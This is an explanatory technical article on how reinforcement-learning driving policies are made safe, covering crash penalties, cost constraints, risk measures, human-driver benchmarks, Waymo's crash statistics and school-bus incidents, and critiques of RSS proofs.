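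Raising the penalty may prevent a policy from ever learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes on nearly every drive, so with a penalty of 99,999 points it scores best by standing still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Developers have often chosen the reward weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Weights chosen this way may suit only one algorithm and one set of test scenarios, and they need not correspond to an acceptable crash rate.

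A fixed penalty also doesn't account for how severe a crash is. Some of the rewards in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues therefore penalize hitting a pedestrian more heavily, or multiply the penalty by $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the car's speed. With $v$ in m/s, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is about 22 times the penalty for one at 2 m/s.

### How discounting changes the calculation

In the earlier example of ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 points for a crash ten seconds ahead counts as only 3.7. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 1 point immediately but may cause a crash ten seconds later. Without discounting, the manoeuvre increases the expected reward only if the probability of a crash is below 10 per cent. Discounting raises that threshold to 27 per cent.

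Discounting can also make a policy more cautious. In the parked-car example, suppose the car would arrive after 20 seconds and any crash would happen after 10. Discounting shrinks the one-point reward for arriving to 0.13 but the crash penalty only to 3.7, so the indifference point falls from 9.1 to 3.5 per cent.

Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, although nearly all the papers they examined used it in training. Their figures therefore describe the rewards as written, which may differ from what the algorithms optimised.

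### Penalties before the crash

If only crashes carry a penalty, the algorithm learns nothing from a near miss. Many developers therefore add smaller penalties or rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies bad or good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed, and warn that it can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They recommend rewarding outcomes, and shaping the reward only with methods that have a guarantee, such as that the best policy will stay the same.

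*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) bases a shaping penalty on RSS distances. For a car following another, the speed-dependent part of the penalty is 1 at contact and falls smoothly to about 0.06 at the RSS distance. With the paper's parameters, this part is 0.59 in state A and 0.88 in state B, whereas a penalty for collisions alone would be zero in both.

The tests used simulated cars in CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights and with a top speed of 6 m/s. The table compares policies trained with and without the risk penalty. The rest of the reward, including a collision penalty, was the same for both.

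| Traffic | Collisions: without | With | Left the road: without | With | Route completed: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 72% | 79% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 60% | 71% |
| Dense | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 52% | 63% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by an average of 21 per cent. This is a drop of 21 percentage points, from about 51 to 30 per cent of drives, so the penalty prevented roughly two in five collisions. The cars also got further along their routes but left the road much more often. If we count both kinds of failure, the average improvement is only 11.5 points. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the extra departures as a necessary trade-off for keeping safe distances, but on a real street a car that leaves the road may hit a pedestrian.

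The new reward is also still lenient by the indifference test. Arriving earns at most 50 points and a crash deducts at most 50, so counting only these terms, driving at top speed scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips.

The choice of penalty also affects how often the car crashes. *Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) compares several penalties on a roundabout in the CARLA simulator. Its proposed penalty is based on a forecast of how far the car's path will overlap with other cars' paths over a short period. A car trained with this penalty collided in 3 per cent of drives and succeeded in 94 per cent. The collision rate was about 10 per cent with a penalty based on time-to-collision, 12.5 per cent with one based on distance, and 22 per cent with no safety term. Adding a simple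 guard that reacted to danger during the drive cut collisions further, to below 1 per cent, without reducing the success rate.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

With a penalty, developers choose how many points a crash costs and then discover how often the trained policy crashes. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) lets them state the acceptable amount of cost directly. It keeps the cost $c_t$ separate from the reward and searches for

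$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\right]$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit on $J_C$. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, everything else has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted, then $J_C$ is the probability of a crash per trip. A limit of 0.01 allows an average of one crash per 100 trips.

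An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies. One earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, and the other earns 70 at a cost of 5. If the cost limit is 8, only the second policy is acceptable, but an algorithm that maximizes reward alone would select the first.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is Lagrangian relaxation. It turns the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training:

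$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)\right]$$

The multiplier λ is the number of reward points that one unit of cost currently subtracts. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ:

1. The policy drives a batch of simulated trips, and the program records rewards and costs.
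2. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. It compares the average cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$$

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. Suppose the limit is 0.01, η is 100 and λ starts at 10. If 5 per cent of trips in a batch end in a crash, λ rises to $10 + 100 \times 0.04 = 14$. If the crash rate in the next batch is 4 per cent, λ rises to 17. Once the rate drops to 0.5 per cent, λ falls by 0.5 per batch, and the policy can take slightly more risk. If training goes well, λ settles at a value that just keeps the policy within the limit.

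Several costs can each have their own limit and multiplier. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2026), for example, uses one multiplier for how fast the car rotates and another for how far it slides sideways.

This procedure does not prevent violations while the policy is learning, because λ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road. If the limit is zero, λ can never fall, because costs are never negative, so developers have to cap it. Once λ reaches the cap, the limit again works as a fixed penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies groups of simulated agents rather than cars, sets a zero limit on collisions and caps λ in this way.

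A realistic limit is also difficult because each batch of trips gives the algorithm almost no useful information about whether the policy is safe enough. Suppose the limit is one crash in a million trips, and the algorithm updates λ after every thousand trips. Even if the policy meets the limit exactly, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no crash, and the remaining batch shows a crash rate a thousand times the limit. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this scarcity of cost signals as the main reason why CMDP methods often fail to eliminate violations.

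### How much a cost limit helps

To get more frequent cost signals, Leng and colleagues predict the paths of the car and nearby vehicles, enlarge the vehicles' outlines slightly and assign a cost if the outlines overlap. They set a limit on this cost and correct any action whose predicted cost is too high. An attention network learns how much weight to give each nearby vehicle.

The tests used simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator. The table gives averages over left turns, right turns and driving straight on. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a general learning algorithm, like PPO. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that the policy should stay within the cost limit. Every version also lost 50 points for a crash. The collision figures include cars leaving the road.

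| Method | Collisions | Goal reached | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, with a cost limit | 25.9% | 73.9% | 10.7 m/s |
| PPO, with a penalty for short distances | 20.9% | 78.9% | 9.9 m/s |
| SAC | 15.2% | 83.3% | 9.4 m/s |
| SAC, with a penalty for short distances | 13.7% | 84.9% | 9.6 m/s |
| SAC, with a Lagrangian cost limit | 12.6% | 85.7% | 9.3 m/s |
| Leng and colleagues, without the attention network | 7.6% | 90.7% | 8.9 m/s |
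| Leng and colleagues, without the cost limit and correction | 4.3% | 95.7% | 8.5 m/s |
| Leng and colleagues, full method | 1.6% | 97.9% | 8.4 m/s |

The full method had by far the fewest collisions and reached the goal most often, although it drove about 10 per cent more slowly than SAC with a Lagrangian limit. The cost limit explains only part of the improvement. The attention network alone reduced the collision rate from 15.2 to 4.3 per cent, while the cost limit and correction without the network reduced it to 7.6 per cent.

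The standard Lagrangian limit had a collision rate only 1.1 points lower than a penalty for short distances, and each method's results varied by about 4 points. CPO also had a cost limit, yet it had the most collisions of all. A cost limit therefore does not ensure safer driving if the policy cannot identify which surrounding vehicles matter.

Hu and colleagues limit predicted risk instead of recorded collisions. A learned model forecasts the traffic several steps ahead, including how other drivers react to one another, and the risk combines the predicted cost with the model's uncertainty. On a long simulated route in SUMO with junctions, a roundabout and a stretch of motorway, the policy collided in 5 per cent of test drives and succeeded in 95 per cent. SAC with an ordinary Lagrangian limit collided in 17 per cent and succeeded in 81 per cent, while plain SAC collided in 24 per cent and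 succeeded in 72 per cent.

The ordinary cost limit again helped only moderately in this experiment, and the results varied by 12 or 13 points. The researchers also tested a rule-based driver that set its speed with a standard car-following formula. It collided in 32 per cent of drives on the long route, but in 3 per cent at two successive junctions with traffic lights and heavy traffic, the same rate as the new method. The more complicated new method therefore had a clear advantage only on the harder route. Hu and colleagues note that they have validated it only in simulation.

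### When the average hides a dangerous trip

A policy can meet its limit and still be dangerous in particular places. Suppose the limit is one crash in 100 trips, and one trip in ten passes through a difficult junction. A policy that crashes on one in ten of those trips, and on no others, meets the limit, but anyone whose route includes the junction faces a 10 per cent chance of a crash. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects more generally that a CMDP limits only the total cost of a trajectory, so a policy can violate a safety requirement at some steps and still stay within the limit.

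Discounting loosens the limit further because it gives later crashes less weight. If crashes happen ten seconds into a drive and discounting reduces their weight to 37 per cent, a limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost allows an actual crash rate of 2.7 per cent.

Researchers have responded with stricter kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost $C$ of a trip may exceed a bound $b$:

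$$P(C > b) \le \varepsilon$$

A chance constraint adds nothing if the only cost is a crash that ends the trip, because the undiscounted expected cost already equals the crash probability. It matters for costs that build up during a trip. For the delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues, a chance constraint would have limited the share of missions that spent more than 20 steps in hazardous zones, a share that could not be seen from the average.

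Developers also have to specify whether ε applies to a trip or to a single step. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute trip has 6,000 steps. If the risks are independent, a crash probability of 0.01 per cent per step gives a 45 per cent chance of a crash on the trip.

State-wise constraints go further and require the expected future cost to stay below the limit in every state:

$$Q_C(s, a) \le d \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and the action } a \text{ chosen there}$$

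In this formula, $Q_C$ is the expected cost after the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm then needs a separate multiplier for each state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes such a method, which makes λ a function of the state, $\lambda(s)$. The multiplier can then be high at the difficult junction and low on an empty motorway, so safe driving on the motorway no longer makes up for crashes at the junction.

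The same paper describes a safety layer that corrects each action using a learned cost. The layer uses a linear formula to approximate how an action affects the cost, then corrects the action as a barrier-based safety filter would, using the predicted cost instead of a barrier function. It therefore needs no hand-made model, but Leng and colleagues warn that a linear approximation may not represent the car's motion accurately.

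*Brain-SAD* (2026) calls limits on the total cost soft and limits at each moment hard. If a collision is already unavoidable, no action by the car can satisfy even a hard limit, and the algorithm keeps raising the multiplier for that state to no effect. The limit makes sense only in states where the car can still meet it, so developers again need to know the boundary of the safe set, which was designed to handle this problem. Jiang and colleagues, who trained a policy for slippery roads, avoided part of the problem by learning a safe set first and using it to define the cost.

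### Counting the worst trips

A limit on average cost also cannot distinguish many minor crashes from a few severe ones. Suppose two policies each drive 1,000 trips. The first has ten crashes of severity 1, and the second has one crash of severity 10. Both have a total cost of 10, or a mean of 0.01 per trip.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction β of trips, where developers choose β. The lowest cost in that fraction is called the value at risk.

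| Measure | Ten crashes of severity 1 | One crash of severity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of all 1,000 trips | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean of the worst 1% (10 trips) | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% (1 trip) | 1 | 10 |

The mean over the worst 0.1 per cent of trips distinguishes the two policies, but the mean over the worst 1 per cent does not, because it averages the second policy's crash with nine harmless trips. The result therefore depends on β, and a small β requires a lot of data. In this example, the mean over the worst 0.1 per cent is computed from a single trip.

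The first policy is also not clearly better. If severity 10 means ten times as much harm, both policies do the same total harm, and a regulator who wants to minimise injuries has no reason to prefer either. CVaR is more useful if the severity scale understates the harm of the worst crashes, or if people consider one disaster worse than several small accidents with the same total harm.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR in a safety layer for a robot that moves through a crowd. Nobody knows exactly how the people or obstacles around the robot will move, so the barrier condition holds only with some probability. The layer requires the condition to hold on average over the worst fraction β of possible movements. This implies a chance constraint. If the average margin in the worst 5 per cent of cases is at least zero, the margin must also be at least zero in the mildest of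 those cases and in the other 95 per cent.

During training, the policy learns how much risk to accept from each nearby obstacle, within a total budget, and how much extra distance to keep. In simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s crossed a 12-metre square with 20 moving obstacles that did not cooperate. It collided in 2.6 per cent of runs, compared with 41.8 per cent for a standard learned policy and 35.0 per cent for that policy with a filter added after training. As in the study by Leng and colleagues, part of the gain came from the network, which Wang and colleagues designed for their method. A policy using this network without the safety layer collided in 19.6 per cent of runs.

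It is unclear how much this safety slows the robot, because two comparisons in the paper give different journey times. In the main comparison, the robot took 6.9 seconds on average, about a tenth longer than the standard policy. In the comparison of the method's components, it took 14.4 seconds, more than twice as long as the version without the safety layer. The simulator gave the robot the correct probabilities for the obstacles' movements, which a car on a real road would have to estimate.

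Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the robot stays safe for a whole run by multiplying the guaranteed probabilities for the individual steps. In their experiments, they set the total risk budget to 0.5 per step. The tighter version of their bound then guarantees roughly an 80 per cent chance of safety over a tenth of a second, but only about 10 per cent over one second. The robot did far better than that in practice, so the proof does not explain its low collision rate.

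## Safety as doing better than a careful human driver

A cost limit works only if someone has first decided how many crashes are acceptable. In the fifth position, that number comes from human driving, and an automated vehicle is safe if it does less harm than a careful person would on the same roads.

One argument for this definition is that it measures what people want from safety, which is fewer deaths and injuries. Researchers can count these directly, without assuming anything about brakes or response times. Another is that society already accepts a human standard. It licenses drivers even though some of them will crash, and courts ask what a careful person would have done. Waymo also argues against delay, citing a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying a system only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

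One way to compare a policy with a careful human driver is to use a reference driver model, which simulates such a driver in one situation at a time. Another is to compare a fleet's crash record with that of human drivers over millions of miles, but those drivers include drunk and distracted people.

### A simulated driver as the benchmark

UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN's vehicle-regulation body approved in 2021, covers systems that take over all the driving for part of a motorway trip. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes the regulation's central requirement, that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive driver would avoid it in the same situation.

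The regulation provides two such models for three kinds of motorway event, as *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains. The simpler model has fixed delays. When another car starts to cut in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

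Suppose the learned car is travelling at 20 m/s when another car cuts in 25 metres ahead at 10 m/s and keeps that speed. The two cars are now in state B. If the simulated driver were at the wheel and began to perceive the risk at that moment, the gap would shrink in three stages:

1. During the 1.15 seconds before braking, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
2. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres, and the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s.
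3. Under full braking, it shrinks by a final 3.9 metres.

The simulated driver needs 21 metres in total and avoids the crash with 4 metres to spare, so the car has to avoid it too. If the other car had cut in only 20 metres ahead, the simulated driver would have crashed, and the collision would count as unpreventable under the regulation.

For other closing speeds Δv, the required gap is approximately

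$$\text{gap}_{\min} \approx 1.45\,\Delta v + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2 \cdot 7.6}$$

The 1.45 seconds is the sum of the two delays and half the time the braking takes to build up. States with at least this gap form a safe set for this driver, provided the other car holds its speed. If the other car brakes at 3 m/s² after cutting in, the driver needs about 39 metres, and the crash in state B becomes unpreventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* objects that the regulation prescribes simplified descriptions of its scenarios without examining them further.

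The choice of driver matters as much. The table keeps the closing speed at 10 m/s and changes one property of the driver at a time, except in the last row.

| Simulated driver | Required gap | Crash preventable from 25 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the regulation | 21.0 m | yes |
| Half a second slower to respond | 26.0 m | no |
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | 26.9 m | no |
| Full braking at once, with no delay | 6.6 m | yes |

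In RSS or a safety filter, assuming slower responses or weaker brakes makes the car more cautious. Here, the same assumptions about the benchmark driver make the standard more lenient, because a less capable driver crashes more often and the car is excused in more situations. A manufacturer would benefit from a slow benchmark driver, so the benchmark model needs to be checked against real people.

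*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared the regulation's two driver models with real drivers in 38 near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study, each involving another vehicle cutting in. One of the models generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three encounters where they had avoided a crash. An automated car could therefore crash in the same three encounters and still pass a test based on that model. The sample somewhat favors the human drivers because it leaves out those who crashed in similar situations, but this does not explain why the model generally braked later.

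The rule for when the simulated driver notices danger can make it react late. If the driver in state B started to perceive the risk only when time-to-collision had fallen from 2.5 to 2 seconds, the gap would by then be 20 metres, one metre less than the driver needs.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) also finds that the estimated share of collisions that are preventable depends strongly on the driver model. It describes a looser test that compares the probability of a collision across a category of scenarios, such as all cut-ins. An automated car can pass this test and still crash in some scenarios that a skilled driver would handle, as long as it does better in others. Total crashes fall, but some of the people hurt would have been safe with a human driver.

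### An always attentive driver

Waymo's benchmark is a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Nobody drives like this all the time, so the benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver. Like the regulation's models, it separates crashes the simulated driver could avoid from those the driver could not. Waymo can also use it to compare how hard the car and the simulated driver would hit something.

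In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school, causing minor injuries. According to a company statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a modeled attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. By this standard, a human could not have prevented the collision, and the car did much better than a human would have.

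The gap between 6 and 14 mph comes from a small difference in timing. If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the car had about 3.2 metres of braking before contact and the simulated driver about 1.2 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in roughly a quarter of a second. The comparison therefore depends on the model predicting human response times to within a fraction of a second.

The comparison also takes the car's approach speed as given. A car that started braking at the same point from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, because $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$. Careful drivers may slow down before a child appears because there is a school nearby and parked cars block the view. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before the collision. RSS includes a duty of care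 where the driver cannot see, and a reference model needs something similar to account for drivers slowing down in advance.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

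| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts about 58. Waymo did these calculations itself, but other researchers can repeat them because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage.

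The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, both for its own cars and for human drivers. If it counted human crashes instead, a collision between two cars would count once and the human rate would look too low. The benchmark also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have higher crash rates.

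Police records miss many human crashes, whereas companies that operate driverless cars must report even minor injuries to NHTSA. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, so it multiplies the recorded rate by $1/0.68 \approx 1.47$. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent rather than 82. Waymo does not correct the other two outcomes in the table.

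The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them, so it provides little evidence about safety in the freeway situations where researchers tested many of the safe-set and RSS methods. The benchmark cities also get almost no snow, and the adjustment for location does not account for the time of day.

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. Its advantage over careful drivers is almost certainly smaller than the published 82 per cent. As a hypothetical example, if impaired and inattentive drivers covered a fifth of all miles but accounted for three-fifths of injury crashes, careful drivers would crash at half the average rate, and Waymo's advantage over them would be 64 per cent.

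In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. To allow for unreported human crashes, they removed Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human crash rate.

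Researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For example, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a crash counted if an airbag had deployed, but not if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. This left 64 crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

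Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate overall and 81 per cent lower for crashes with injuries. The result depends somewhat on the researchers' judgement about each report, but if they had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 37 per cent lower. Many people also fail to report crashes that a reasonable person would, so the recorded human rate is lower than the true one.

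Results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where IIHS notes that the sample was relatively small. Small samples leave a wide range of possible crash rates. For example, if a fleet had two crashes where the human rate predicts two, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to more than three times that rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

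Both comparisons include crashes that other drivers caused. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. Under RSS, the following driver would be responsible for most of these crashes. A crash record includes them regardless of blame, so a policy that repeatedly braked without reason would have a worse record.

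### What zero crashes can prove

A fleet that has had no serious crashes may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough. If crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in N miles is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of seeing none is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

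Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its cities. The table applies the formula to each city, with rates per million miles.

| City | Miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Chance of no crashes at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | less than 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

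The reduction is 100 per cent in all three cities, but the evidence is strong only in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of the same record.

Deaths are much rarer. To show that its death rate was below the national rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death. A fleet whose true rate was half the national one would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 per cent chance of none. If the test allowed some deaths, the same fleet would have to drive roughly 1.6 billion miles, almost six times what Waymo had driven by June 2026, to have about an 80 per cent chance of showing that its rate was lower. The national figure includes freeways and rural roads, so a fair benchmark for city streets could require more miles or fewer.

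Waymo likewise considers its mileage too small for a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately. Instead, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but because every crash in the sample began with one, it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that an automated system might cause.

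### The system on the road and the next release

A fleet's crash record reflects the whole system, including the sensors, the choice of streets, any independent safety layer and the staff who assist the cars remotely. The learned policy is only one part of this system, so a fleet could have a good record despite a poor policy, just as the safety filter masked a poor policy in the motorway studies.

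The record also combines many software versions. Waymo pools them because smaller samples would make the statistics less certain, and it uses separate tests and its safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. At the human benchmark rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than human drivers. In October 2025, when the fleet was covering about 2 million miles a week, that would have taken seven weeks. Showing the same for deaths would have taken more than two years. Waymo would have this evidence only after putting the release on public roads, and by then it would probably have replaced it.

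### Dangerous acts without a crash

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation, lists no crashes or injuries, so Waymo's crash statistics count the trip as safe.

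NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated all affected vehicles by 17 November and recalled the software in December.

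The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the behaviour was harmless. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an e-mail sent to Waymo in late November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents of passing school buses documented by the city's school district. Even if none of 19 such passes leads to a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision risk is still about 15 per cent per pass, far higher than anyone would accept for children getting off a bus.

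A comparison with human drivers could still cover such acts, but it would have to count violations per encounter with a stopped school bus instead of crashes per mile. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of these encounters and for every incident, with or without a collision. Someone would also have to choose the human standard, because people pass stopped school buses too.

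An incident in Austin in January 2026 shows how much that choice matters. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, all driven by humans, also passed the bus. The car did no worse than those drivers, but a careful driver would have stayed stopped.

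In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry because most of the reported school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo completed the software fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). A violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer catches it, so a count of every school-bus encounter from the cars' own recordings would be better evidence of whether the problem is solved.

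## Do proofs about a traffic model hold on real roads?

The creators of RSS argued for proofs partly because crash records take so long to become informative. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, recount the estimate that it takes about a billion hours of data to show by driving alone that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours. Collecting that much data would take 1,000 employees 114 years of driving day and night, and they would have to start again after every update. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has recorded.

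Critics reply that the guarantee then depends entirely on the assumptions. Some of the most detailed criticism comes from a project that Intel funded to check and improve RSS. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirm the following-distance formula for common situations, but doubt that a real car can determine the formula's inputs.

### How other drivers brake and cut in

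The formula assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that people already assume this, since nobody expects the car ahead to brake like a race car. Koopman and colleagues point out that better tyres or brakes can raise the limit. The formula leaves out crashes in which the front car stops almost instantly. In one example from Koopman and colleagues, with both cars at 25 m/s, covering these crashes raises the required gap from 40.5 to 72.4 metres.

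Hard braking is rare, at least on motorways. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, examined three hours of drone recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. Braking of 4 m/s² or harder occurred in 0.15 per cent of car-following cases, and braking beyond a typical $b_{\max}$ of 8 m/s² must be even rarer.

Cut-ins are a much bigger problem. In *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, Althoff and Lösch used 2005 recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on a boulevard and a highway in the United States. They calculated the gap each car needed to the car ahead, assuming that both could brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car held its speed for a fixed delay before braking. They set this delay at 2 seconds for a person, including the time to reach full braking, and 0.3 seconds for an automated car.

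| Share of cases with too short a gap | Boulevard, person | Boulevard, automated | Highway, person | Highway, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While following | 51.6% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| Just after another car merged in front | 48.3% | 10.6% | 78.6% | 14.1% |

The percentages leave out gaps more than five times the safe distance. Even with quick reactions, an automated car would have been outside its safe set after roughly one in seven merges on the highway, through no fault of its own. A proof that a car inside the set stays there does not cover these cases. *Vision Zero* (2019) says that accidents caused by bad decisions could disappear if everybody complies with RSS, but this does not cover them either, because more than half of the recorded driving broke a simpler rule.

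The same figures also support those who defend proofs. An automated car that kept the same spacing as human drivers would have been at a safe distance about 97 to 99 per cent of the time, simply because it reacts sooner.

### Fitting RSS to recorded driving

How often drivers violate RSS depends on its parameters, and Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies its RSS software, only suggests values. Several researchers have therefore used recorded traffic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose values for German motorways to match the local rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the formula requires about 48 metres at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50.

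With these values, the required gap in state A is 32 metres, so the actual gap of 25 metres is too short. Althoff and Lösch's formula requires 40 metres for a human driver and 6 for an automated car. In state B, their automated car needs 24.75 metres, so the 25-metre gap is sufficient by 25 centimetres.

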